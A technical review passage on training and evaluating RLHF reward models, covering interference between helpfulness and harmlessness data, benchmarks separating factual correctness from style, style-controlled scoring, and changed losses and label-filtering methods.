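Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, used the public version of this dataset to look for interference in small models. They chose three sizes each of SmolLM2 and GPT-2, neither of which goes above 1.7 billion parameters. For each size, they trained models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, with three random seeds, for a total of 54. These are average accuracies on five of their tests of helpfulness, all in pairwise format:

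| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, easy | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| AlpacaEval, hard | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| MT-Bench, medium | 47.5% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| LLMBar, natural | 44.4% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| LLMBar, adversarial (neighbour) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

The first four tests contain fairly ordinary instructions. In the adversarial test, the rejected response looks good but does not do what the prompt asked.

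Tanwar and Atanasova's results suggest that mixed training only slightly reduced performance on helpfulness tests, although they conclude that it causes substantial interference. Across all 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50.3% and the helpfulness-only models 51.3%. The mixed models look much worse only on adversarial tests, where the harmlessness-only models did best.

The researchers attribute the harmlessness-only models' success on those tests to greater robustness against deceptive responses. A simpler explanation is that these models preferred whichever response appeared less helpful. That would explain why they scored 74% on the adversarial test, where the more helpful-looking response is the bad one, and below 18% on AlpacaEval, where it is the good one.

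Tanwar and Atanasova define retention to measure what mixing loses. They take every pair that at least one of the two single-criterion models gets right and calculate the share that the mixed model also gets right. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the harmlessness tests.

Retention is hard to interpret when the two specialists have opposite preferences. One of them is then right on nearly every pair, so retention is almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy. For example, on the adversarial test in the table, retention was 0.24 and accuracy was 21%. To retain everything, the mixed model would have to agree with whichever specialist was right on each pair.

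The harmlessness tests provide better evidence of interference. On a test of refusing dangerous requests, the harmlessness-only models ranked 95.8% of pairs correctly and retention was 0.43, which implies that the mixed models ranked no more than about 45% correctly. By the same calculation, the mixed models got no more than about 40% right on another refusal test, where the harmlessness-only models scored 88.7%.

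The specialists succeeded partly because they almost always preferred refusals, and they were right on only 5.8% of questions that sounded dangerous but deserved an answer. Some movement away from refusals was therefore desirable, but the shift went too far when accuracy on dangerous requests fell below chance.

The mixed models may have leaned towards helpfulness because there was more helpfulness data. Bai and colleagues had about twice as many comparisons for helpfulness as for harmlessness in their original experiments. If a small model cannot reliably tell from the prompt which criterion applies, the larger group of labels will influence its scores more. A compromise between conflicting labels would also explain why the mixed models' score gaps were smaller than the specialists', even on pairs the mixed models ranked correctly.

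Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the source of the conflict inside the networks. They identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation for each criterion and found that nearly half were the same for both. Copying the activity of these shared neurons from the helpfulness model and from the harmlessness model into the mixed model shifted its scores in opposite directions. This supports the idea that the two criteria use the same parts of the network in incompatible ways. The overlap is weaker evidence, because all the models of a given type start from the same base model, and some of its neurons may be highly active on almost any text.

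In another experiment, the researchers switched off the neurons linked to harmlessness in the harmlessness-only models. Accuracy fell by an average of 12 points on harmlessness tests and rose slightly on helpfulness tests. Nearly all the larger changes on the helpfulness tests moved accuracy towards the chance level. It rose from 17.8% to 35.4% on the easy AlpacaEval pairs and fell from 74.3% to 62.3% on the adversarial test. The slight overall rise may mean that the neurons suppressed helpfulness, but damaging any strongly biased model could have a similar effect, whether or not the neurons represented a particular criterion.

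### What separates interference from transfer

The experiments differ in several ways that could determine whether mixing helps.

| Experiment | Model size | Examples per task or source | Relation between the criteria | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quan, three writing tasks | 1.8 billion | 3,315 to 6,498 | Unrelated | Lower accuracy on all three |
| Liu and colleagues, three kinds of image | 8 billion | 104,000 to 125,000 | The same | Gains on two, no change on one |
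| Wang and colleagues, StackExchange topics | 7 billion | 800,000 in the full mixture | The same | Little change |
| Malik and colleagues, Tulu and Skywork | 7 to 70 billion | 270,000 and 80,000 | Partly different | Higher average, small loss on focus |
| Bai and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | 13 million to 52 billion | 96,000 and 44,000 | Often opposed | More robust in larger models |

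The evidence is most direct for **model size**, because Bai and colleagues varied it while training on the same kinds of data. Their result does not show whether larger models are better at recognising the kind of request or represent the qualities of a response in more detail, so that one task's updates disturb another's less. The 70-billion-parameter results in RewardBench 2 don't settle this either. Adding Skywork to Tulu raised one such model's average from 66.2 to 72.2, but without a Skywork-only version for comparison, it is unclear whether the larger model also avoided the loss on focus.

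The amount of data per task could plausibly explain Quan's results, but the experiment doesn't vary it. With more examples of each writing task, even a 1.8-billion-parameter model might learn all three, or the interference might remain because the model is too small. Comparing Quan with Liu and colleagues can't separate these possibilities, because Liu and colleagues used both more data and a larger model.

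Shared criteria seem to make mixing safer. In the StackExchange and Visual-ERM experiments, where one standard applied to every task, mixing caused no clear loss. However, Bai and colleagues' large models learned both criteria even though they were opposed, and mixing harmed Quan's small models even though the criteria were unrelated. Predicting the result therefore requires knowing something about the model and the data, as well as how the criteria relate.

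A shared reward model can lose accuracy even when the prompt reveals the task. This happened with Quan's mix of roleplay, chitchat and requests for text, although these tasks are easy enough to tell apart that Quan's later system uses a small classifier to assign them to separate models. The prompt matters more when the criteria are opposed. When Siththaranjan and colleagues hid the criterion from their combined model, it fell between the two specialist models.

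An experiment could separate these explanations by training models with and without a tag in each prompt that states the criterion, at several model sizes and with several amounts of data per task. If the tag removed most of a small model's loss, the model probably could not tell which criterion applied without it. If the loss remained but shrank with more pairs per task, the model probably had too little data to learn each task. If the loss remained even with plenty of data and disappeared only in larger models, that would suggest limited capacity.

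## Tests that separate factual correctness from style

An ordinary accuracy figure can't show whether a reward model is scoring correctness or style, because the more accurate response in a pair is usually also the better presented one. Benchmark builders often take the chosen response from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model, and the strong model's answer tends to be better in both respects. A reward model could rank such pairs correctly just by recognising the strong model's layout. A better test varies correctness and style independently and reports accuracy separately for pairs in which the less accurate response is better presented.

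### The RM-Bench grid

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to write nearly all the responses, right and wrong, so that knowing which model wrote a response is of little help in judging whether it is right. For the chat section, GPT-4o answered factual questions and then inserted errors into its own answers. Human annotators checked that the original answers were correct and that the altered ones contained errors. For mathematics and code, the researchers sampled many answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety section pairs refusals with harmful answers, and useful answers with needless refusals.

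By default GPT-4o writes long answers with headers, lists and bold text. The researchers had it make two more versions of each response, one with the markdown removed and one cut down to the key information. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong responses, which make nine pairs. For the chat section, the grid below shows how often FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a reward model based on Llama 3, scored the correct response higher.

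| Correct response | Against wrong, concise | Against wrong, detailed plain text | Against wrong, detailed markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed plain text | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed markdown | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

The model's normal accuracy is 72.1%, averaged over the diagonal cells, where both responses have the same style. Its easy accuracy is 93.3%, measured below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style. Its hard accuracy is 18.6%, measured above the diagonal, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

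The model ranks 83.6% of the concise pairs correctly (top row), so it can often detect the error. When the wrong answer is the detailed one, accuracy falls to 3.8%, or 7 of 183 prompts.

Keeping the two styles fixed and swapping which response is correct separates the effect of correctness from that of style. Between a concise and a detailed response, the model picks the detailed one 99.5% of the time when the detailed response is correct and 96.2% when it is wrong, a difference of only 3.3 percentage points. Between plain text and markdown, it picks markdown 80.3% of the time when the markdown response is correct and 50.3% when it is wrong, a difference of 30 points.

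Length overrides factual correctness far more than markdown does, but the concise chat answers average only 40 tokens, while the detailed plain ones average 350 to 400. A 40-token answer leaves out most of the content, so some of the preference for longer answers is for information rather than style.

One of the researchers' examples concerns Schrödinger's cat. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, another reward model, gave 4.48 to a sentence saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66, whereas using the correct word made a difference of only 0.01. The example is debatable, because the cat's state in the thought experiment is entangled with the atom's and a physicist might accept both sentences.

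Accuracy on the hard pairs means little without accuracy on the easy ones, because a model that always preferred the plainer response would score 100% on the hard pairs and 0% on the easy pairs.

### RM-Bench scores in 2024 and 2025

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 models. These four illustrate the range among the 20 with the best overall scores, averaged over the benchmark's four sections:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
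|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

SOLAR has the best hard accuracy of the 20, but its low easy accuracy suggests that it leans towards plainer answers. Its normal accuracy shows that it isn't much better than the others at spotting errors.

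The Skywork model had the highest overall average, but its hard accuracy was only 46.6%, and the researchers concluded that even the best models did worse than guessing when the style was misleading. Hard accuracy varied widely between sections. The model scored 33.9% on chat, 28.4% on mathematics and 30.7% on code, which implies about 93% on safety. A refusal is easy to recognise in any layout, so style has little chance to affect the safety score.

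These results are from 2024, and newer reward models score higher, at least when style isn't misleading. One of the 72-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues trained in 2025 reached 85.7% on chat, 87.8% on mathematics and 72.2% on code. They dropped the style grid and adjusted for style statistically, so the fairest comparison is with normal accuracy, where the Skywork model scored 80.0% on chat and 65.9% on mathematics. The gain in mathematics is large, but the gain in chat is less certain because that section now has only 129 prompts and the standard error is about 3 points. Only the hard cells of the grid would show how well the newer models resist a misleading style.

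### Polished errors in OffsetBias

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, concentrated on cases where style misleads. They collected pairs that language-model judges got wrong, guessed what had attracted the judges to the worse response, and tested each guess on further examples. Six biases held up. Judges favoured longer responses, and they trusted responses with specific details such as citations, figures and technical terms. The remaining four have less to do with style:

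- inventing content when the prompt refers to a text that isn't there
- continuing an input text instead of following the instruction about it
- answering a question embedded in the input text
- repeating familiar knowledge instead of what the prompt asked for

The bias towards specific details shows how hard it is to separate factual correctness from style. A precise figure or a named source is good evidence of accuracy when it is genuine, but a judge who doesn't know the subject can't tell whether it is.

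The researchers turned these biases into a benchmark of 80 handmade cases. A judge they had trained began to lose accuracy when the wrong response was more than twice as long as the right one, so in every category except length they kept the two within that ratio.

They also built 8,504 training pairs, which Wang and colleagues later used as a test. For about a third of the pairs, GPT-4 changed an instruction into a similar one and answered that instead. This fluent but off-topic answer became the rejected response, and the chosen response was usually a plainer answer to the original instruction. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote a response with a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a missing part. The researchers then discarded pairs that two existing judges both ranked correctly. This filter probably raised the proportion of mislabelled pairs, because a good judge disagrees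 with a wrong label and so appears to have made a mistake.

The wrong response is polished in every pair, so there is no control condition. A reward model that penalised polish would score well, just as Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness-only models did on adversarial pairs. Such a model would have low easy accuracy on RM-Bench.

Park and colleagues also tested judges on LLMBar, which has both ordinary and adversarial pairs. GPT-3.5 was right on 80.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 20.1% of one adversarial set. GPT-4o, a more capable judge, dropped less, from 96.5% to 79.1%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the adversarial set rose from 32.1% to 64.2% after training on 268,000 pairs from existing preference datasets. Ordinary preference data can evidently teach a model not to be misled by presentation, even if the same data also reward good presentation.

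### Votes and verified answers in Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which tests reward models against two kinds of label. The human-preference half has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The correctness half has 2,555 questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and 32 sampled responses to each. The errors in these responses are ones that language models made without being told to. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* argues that inserting errors, as RM-Bench does in its chat section, introduces its own biases.

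LMArena, which runs the website, included a baseline that scores responses only by length. The vote figures below cover the 5,195 comparisons on hard prompts.

| Grader | Agreement with votes | Accuracy on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% |
| Length only | 59.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% |
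| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% |

The length baseline predicted people's votes about as well as a reward model with 340 billion parameters. On correctness it did worse than chance, but only because it scored 31% on the programming questions. Wang and colleagues traced the unusual link between short and correct solutions in that set to one of the four models that wrote the responses. On the other four sets the baseline averaged 49.5%, so length was almost no help in predicting whether an answer was correct.

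A reward model can do well on both halves, as Athene-RM-70B did by ranking first on each. Across the nine reward models in both of LMArena's tables, the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.73, but that depends heavily on the best and worst models. Among the other seven, it is −0.28.

The OffsetBias model came second on correctness but matched the votes no better than the length baseline. This would be expected if training on polished errors had removed a preference for style that voters hold. However, the two halves use different responses, so no pair has both a vote and a correctness label, and the scores can't show how often people voted for a wrong answer over a right one.

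### Style-controlled scoring

Researchers can also adjust for style after the fact, without writing new responses. The method that Wang and colleagues adapted from Chatbot Arena uses four style features: length in tokens and the numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. For each feature, they calculate a relative difference between the two responses:

(feature in response 1 − feature in response 2) / (feature in response 1 + feature in response 2)

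They put these differences on a common scale and add them to the reward model's score gap D, each with its own weight:

R = αD + β₁(length) + β₂(lists) + β₃(headers) + β₄(bold)

A logistic regression then fits the weights by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on the test labels, with R in place of the score gap. The uncontrolled comparison fits only α, with all the β weights set to zero.

For example, suppose an annotator preferred a response of 300 tokens to one of 100 with the same formatting. The relative difference in length is (300 − 100)/(300 + 100) = 0.5. If the reward model scored the longer response 0.2 lower, and α and β₁ are both 1, then R is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. Controlling for length turns an error into a correct prediction and lowers the loss on the pair from 0.80 to 0.55.

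The method adjusts every reward model's scores with the best simple use of style, so a style-neutral model isn't penalised relative to one that matches the annotators' style preferences. Those preferences remain in the labels. If a model rewards length more than the annotators do, β₁ can be negative and cancel the excess. Fitting the β weights can't raise the loss, because the regression could always set them to zero, so the size of the fall is the result that matters.

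Wang and colleagues found that controlling for style hardly changed the loss on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed detailed guidelines. It changed the loss considerably on Chatbot Arena votes and GPT-4's labels, and the difference grew with training and model size as the reward models relied less on style. Without style control, the 72-billion-parameter model looked no better than the 7-billion-parameter one. With it, the larger model did better overall, though still slightly worse than the smaller model on GPT-4's labels.

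The α weight also rescales the scores, so wider score gaps can't explain why performance on these labels still didn't improve with further training.

The GPT-4 labels come from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). For each request, GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer should have, then graded each response against them. Its choices on helpfulness matched those of human annotators on 75.4% of a sample of pairs. Although this procedure is closely tied to content, it may still favour longer responses because they have more room to cover all five features.

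Wang and colleagues credit HelpSteer2's stability to careful annotation. That is plausible, but the three datasets also contain different prompts and responses. HelpSteer2's annotators also rated verbosity separately, which may have kept length from influencing their helpfulness ratings. Having the same annotators label a sample of Chatbot Arena pairs would show how much the annotators matter.

### An objection to style control

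Readers often have good reasons to care about form. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a longer answer may cover a point that a shorter one misses. The regression can't distinguish this kind of value from decoration. Its length weight absorbs any unscored quality that tends to accompany length. A reward model that judges completeness well can then lose part of its advantage, because the regression uses length as a rough substitute for completeness in models that judge it less well.

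Style control is usually defended as a way to compare reward models, not a judgement about what readers ought to want. It leaves the labels unchanged, and a developer who cares about formatting can read the uncontrolled result beside the controlled one. This addresses the objection that control treats form as worthless, but not the problem that tastes vary by task. Zhou and colleagues note that people want concise answers to summary questions but not necessarily in creative writing, and a single weight for length has to average over both.

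RM-Bench avoids some of this problem because its markdown and plain versions are meant to have the same content. It only requires the reward model to score a correct answer above a wrong one, whatever the layout. Few people would dispute that requirement when the error is a wrong drug dose, but a sensible reader could prefer either a correct 40-token summary or a 400-token explanation with one minor slip.

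### What the labels reward

Style can bias labels even when annotators are trying to judge accuracy. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment with outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertive wording distorted how annotators marked errors, and they preferred more assertive outputs overall. Factuality and inconsistency also had too little influence on their preference scores.

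If annotators overlook mistakes in confident prose, labels meant to record correctness will also favour confident answers. Controlling for length and markdown won't remove this bias, because a short, unformatted answer can be as assertive as a long, formatted one. Labels based on unit tests or known answers don't have this problem.

Sources also differ in how much they reward length and formatting. Liu and colleagues' results include four 13-billion-parameter reward models from one series, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset:

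| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% | 71.5 |
| StackExchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% | 63.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% | 19.5 |
| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% | 16.1 |

The gap in the last column roughly measures reliance on style. It is more than three times as large for the two datasets labelled by website users' votes as for the other two, while normal accuracy differs by only 7 points. The HH-RLHF model had the highest normal accuracy and one of the smallest gaps, so relying on style didn't help these models find errors.

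A reward model trained on StackExchange votes need not keep the voters' preference for longer answers. WorldPM, trained on 15 million StackExchange pairs instead of 60,000, reached about 90% accuracy on RM-Bench's chat errors. After Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter version further on three general preference datasets, its accuracy on those errors was between 79% and 85%. They suggest that further training easily disrupts simple features. The new labels may also have depended less on factual accuracy than on other qualities.

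### Whether facts and style trade off

A single score can rank the correct response higher in every cell of the RM-Bench grid. If the score is the sum of a correctness bonus and a style bonus, the correct response always wins as long as the correctness bonus is larger than the largest possible style bonus. Style then decides only between equally accurate responses, so someone who likes headers and lists would still get them. In the Schrödinger example, the correctness bonus is 0.01 and would have to be more than 0.19.

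A real trade-off arises only when labels conflict on the same kind of pair. If most annotators prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one, a reward model can rank the correct answer higher only by contradicting the majority's labels.

RM-Bench's chat results suggest correlation instead. Liu and colleagues tested both FsfairX and the OffsetBias reward model, which is a modified version of it. In the chat section, OffsetBias had higher hard accuracy (39.3% compared with 18.6%), higher normal accuracy (80.7% compared with 72.1%) and slightly higher easy accuracy. Across all four sections, its easy accuracy was 2 points lower and its hard accuracy 7 points higher. Easy accuracy fell more in mathematics, from 82.7% to 73.1%, while hard accuracy rose from 41.8% to 48.3%. Normal accuracy in mathematics fell by a point, so the model relied less on style there without getting better at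 finding errors.

Some failures that look like a preference for style may just be failures to detect the error, which leave style to determine which answer scores higher. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, but Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores for right and wrong answers in mathematics and code still overlapped heavily.

Researchers could check this by looking inside a reward model. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests how well reward models' internal representations capture six dimensions of preference, and finds that the models often do poorly at capturing several at once. Researchers could apply the same technique to the hard cells of RM-Bench. If a simple classifier could identify the wrong answer from the representations even though the reward model scored that answer higher, the fault would lie in how the model weighs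 that information when scoring. If the classifier also failed, better balanced labels alone might not be enough.

The argument for a real conflict is that voters favour longer answers where length is unrelated to correctness, and may be swayed by confident wording. But people often can't check the answers they vote on, so someone who votes for a polished error may be mistaken about the facts rather than deliberately choosing polish.

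Asking people to label the RM-Bench grid would show whether they choose polished errors because they miss the error or because they value style over accuracy. Half of the annotators would see the pairs as they are, and half would also see a note pointing out the error. If only the informed group chose the plain correct answer, the conflict between preference and correctness would come from missing information, and verified labels would resolve it. If informed annotators still chose the polished error in most pairs, developers would have to decide whether a reward model should learn that preference.

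## Trials of changed losses, labels and starting points

Developers can change the loss, correct or discard labels, or start from a different model, and the reward model will still give a single score. Iterative Data Smoothing and Cohere's soft labels are changes of this kind, while ensembles and separate experts need more than one model or score. Most of the trials compare the accuracy of finished models, which is only indirect evidence that training became more stable.

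### A margin for clear preferences

The Bradley-Terry loss treats a label the same way whether the annotator found the chosen response much better or hardly better. For Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta asked annotators how strong each preference was and used the answer in the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

The margin m is larger for clear preferences than for slight ones. If a pair has a score gap of 1.5 and a margin of 1, its loss is the same as that of a pair with a gap of 0.5 and no margin. The margin therefore raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.47 and the slope from 0.18 to 0.38, so training keeps widening the gap for longer. A wide gap should make the pair's order less likely to change when a later batch shifts the scores.

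When labels conflict, margins can change which response the model ranks first. In the earlier example, 60% of labels followed correctness and 40% followed style, and the loss was lowest at a gap of 0.405 in favour of the correct response. If the correctness labels record slight preferences (m = 0) and the style labels record strong ones (m = 2), the loss is lowest at a gap of −0.27, so the model ranks the polished wrong response first. If the margins are swapped, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.73 in favour of the correct response.

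Margins give the model some information about how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, which plain comparisons leave out. A developer could use them to make a dangerous factual error count for more than a dislike of bullet points. But annotators have to use the rating scale in the same way. If those from one source say "much better" more readily than the others, their criterion will have more influence on the model.

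Meta dropped the margin when it trained the reward model for Llama 3, because its benefit had shrunk as the data grew. Lambert describes a similar pattern in RLHF more generally, where researchers often add regularisation (extra constraints on training) to stabilise an experiment and then find they can remove it in the next generation of models.

### Limits on the size of scores

If all the labels for a pair agree, ordinary training never stops widening its gap. A penalty on squared scores gives the gap a limit. Suppose the two scores are Δ/2 and −Δ/2, and the penalty is λ times the sum of their squares. The best gap then satisfies

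1 − σ(Δ) = λΔ

With λ at 0.01, the gap stops growing at about 3.4. The best gap for a 60/40 split falls only from 0.405 to 0.39. The penalty mainly limits the gap on the pairs that are easiest to fit and doesn't resolve conflicts between labels.

Hong and colleagues (2025) use a different penalty, which they call batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. It grows as the sum of the scores in a batch moves away from zero. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain this sum, so scores can drift up or down together during training. For example, scores of 12 and 10 give the same loss as scores of 1 and −1, but the first pair sums to 22 and the second to zero.

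Hong and colleagues designed the penalty to curb extreme scores, but it doesn't directly limit the gap between scores, because 10 and −10 sum to zero. Shifting both scores in a pair by the same amount can't change pairwise accuracy, so any gain in accuracy would have to come through changes in the network's internal representation.

### Keeping the layer that writes text

Developers normally replace the layer that predicts the next token, but Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HAF-RM*, keep it, add the scoring layer beside it and train both:

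loss = −log σ(Δ) + α × policy loss

policy loss = −log σ(τ × (log-ratio of the chosen response − log-ratio of the rejected response))

A response's log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under a fixed reference model. The second formula is the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues set α to 0.2 and τ to 0.1.

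They argue that an ordinary reward model gets too little guidance from one score per response. The policy loss depends on the probability of every token, so it gives the shared network more detailed feedback, and it may also keep the network's internal representation from degrading. Their mathematical argument gives little support to the claim that joint training improves ranking. Its first result is that joint training reduces the error in token probabilities, which is expected because the joint loss includes that error.

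Liu and colleagues trained models on each of five public datasets, with between 8,700 and 47,600 pairs, and averaged their accuracies.

| Base model | Ordinary reward model | DPO alone | HAF-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 69.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Mistral-7B, base version | 67.1% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 73.2% | 75.9% | 76.5% |

HAF-RM's gain on Phi-2 came mostly from two datasets. Accuracy rose by 12.1 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and by 8.0 on a safety dataset, while the changes on the other three ranged from −0.3 to 2.4. The Phi-2 comparison is the fairest because both methods used the same learning rate. On the Mistral models, HAF-RM's learning rate was three times that of the ordinary reward model.

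Liu and colleagues then trained on an even mixture of all five datasets. HAF-RM had the best overall accuracy for all three base models. Compared with training on each dataset separately, DPO lost a lot of accuracy on the helpfulness data and on Chatbot Arena votes, while HAF-RM and the ordinary reward model kept more of theirs. The researchers present these results in a chart without exact figures, and suggest that DPO fits the most prominent features of the combined data.

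The HAF-RM paper also tested models on datasets they had not been trained on. On datasets of the same broad type (safety or chat), HAF-RM beat the ordinary reward model by an average of 0.9 to 2.3 points. On related parts of RewardBench, the paper reports an average gain of 8.35 points for Phi-2, but this is the sum of the five gains, and their average is 1.7. The Mistral gains of 6.8 and 7.8 are averages, though one or two datasets account for most of each.

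The policy loss needs probabilities from the reference model as well, which adds computation. It also makes it harder to judge when to stop training. Models trained with the policy loss reached a given loss in a fraction of the time but overfitted sooner, so Liu and colleagues had to stop training early.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) introduced GRM, which, like HAF-RM, keeps the text-generating layer. GRM adds text-generation losses so that the hidden states (the network's internal values) remain useful for writing text. It is meant mainly to protect what the base model has already learned, whereas HAF-RM puts more weight on learning preferences token by token. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trains its reward model with GRM's technique but also constrains the policy separately,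 so its results don't show how much the technique contributes on its own.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If a developer knows that a share ε of labels is wrong, the loss can take this into account. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, tested two such corrections on reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B. The first smooths every label, much like Cohere's soft labels:

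loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

With ε at 0.2, the best gap for any pair with a single label is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The second correction subtracts the expected effect of the errors:

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this loss is exactly the ordinary loss on clean labels. But the correction magnifies the influence of each label. With ε at 0.4, the weights on the two terms are 3 and 2, and the slope never falls below 2, however wide the gap between the two scores. The corrected loss for a single labelled pair has no minimum, so repeated training on that pair can push the scores apart even faster than ordinary training.

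Zhang and colleagues flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the training labels and averaged five accuracy results for each method. With 20% flipped, ordinary training scored 67.8%, smoothing 69.9% and the unbiased correction 70.0%. With 40% flipped, ordinary training scored 62.8%, smoothing 61.9% and the unbiased correction 62.3%, so neither method improved on ordinary training.

### Two models that filter each other's data

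Zhang and colleagues' own method, Collaborative Reward Modeling, is designed to identify which labels are wrong. They first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and recorded the loss on each pair. They called the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss "robust" and the other half "non-robust". They also called the half whose loss varied most "ambiguous", and this group overlaps with the other two.

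They then trained a new reward model on each half. In their training curves, the model trained on robust pairs learned fastest and generalised best. GPT-4 compared the responses of policies trained with these reward models against reference responses. On helpfulness prompts, the policy whose reward model was trained on the robust half won 40.7% of comparisons and lost 21.6%, while the policy whose reward model was trained on the full dataset won 32.0% and lost 25.0%.

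A high loss can have several causes. In one of the non-robust examples, a user asks for help stealing a neighbour's jewellery, and the chosen response explains how while the rejected one declines. The label could be a mistake, or the annotator could have judged only helpfulness. High-loss pairs may also be the most useful for training. In the WorldPM runs, most of the later improvement came from pairs where the chosen response was shorter, which the early model often got wrong. A strict filter early in training could have removed many of the pairs that weakened the model's preference for length.

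A model that filters its own data also tends to keep the labels that agree with its existing mistakes. Collaborative Reward Modeling uses two models to reduce this problem:

1. At the start of each epoch, one of the models scores all the pairs, and the researchers sort them from the widest gap to the narrowest, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones.
2. For each batch, both models calculate the loss on every pair.
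3. Each model selects the pairs with the lowest losses, keeping 70% or 80% of the batch, and the other model trains on that selection.
4. After training, the researchers test both models on held-out pairs and keep the better one.

The random flips in these experiments contradict a consistent pattern, so they tend to have high losses. Labels that follow a legitimate minority criterion can also have high losses, so the filter can remove them too. In the 60/40 example, the loss at the best gap is 0.51 for a correctness label and 0.92 for a style label. A filter that dropped the 30 highest-loss labels out of 100 would remove only style labels. This would leave a split of 60 to 10, giving the majority more influence and raising the best gap from 0.405 to 1.79.

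Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on RewardBench overall and on its chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning sections. The last column below is the unweighted average of the four section accuracies. Each entry gives the accuracy with ordinary training first and with collaborative filtering second.

| Training data | Labels flipped | Reported overall accuracy | Average of the four sections |
|---|---|---|---|
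| HH-RLHF | 0% | 66.5%, 77.6% | 71.3%, 76.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 65.8%, 76.2% | 70.5%, 74.4% |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 64.4%, 74.4% | 67.3%, 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 71.8%, 74.6% | 71.6%, 71.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 70.2%, 74.0% | 72.3%, 71.3% |
| Skywork | 0% | 83.9%, 86.2% | 83.8%, 85.6% |
| Skywork | 20% | 69.4%, 78.8% | 72.7%, 79.2% |
| Skywork | 40% | 60.6%, 69.4% | 61.6%, 66.9% |

The table leaves out UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped because its results for ordinary training are identical in every section to those for HH-RLHF with no labels flipped. One of the two sets of results is probably a copying error, so the first row of the table is also uncertain.

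Zhang and colleagues emphasise a gain of 9.9 points on HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped. The plain average rose by only 1.5 points, because reasoning rose from 72.5% to 86.2% while safety fell from 71.2% to 68.9% and hard chat from 44.1% to 34.9%. Hard chat contains many pairs in which the worse response looks better, so the filtered model became easier to mislead. On UltraFeedback with 20% of labels flipped, reasoning rose by 12 points and safety fell by 19. The results on Skywork are more convincing, as the plain average rose by 5 to 7 points when labels were noisy.

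Much of the improvement may come from sorting the pairs from easy to hard. On HH-RLHF, a single model trained in this order without filtering reached 73.7% on clean labels and 71.5% with 40% of labels flipped, about two-thirds of the full method's reported gain in each case. A single model that filtered pairs by its own losses did worse, at 71.2% and 67.6%. Sorting needs only one extra scoring pass per epoch, so it is worth testing on its own with other datasets.

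The full method also needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong. With 40% of labels flipped, discarding 30% of each batch gave an overall accuracy of 74.4%, but discarding 10% or 40% gave about 70%. Zhang and colleagues suggest having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data to estimate the error rate.

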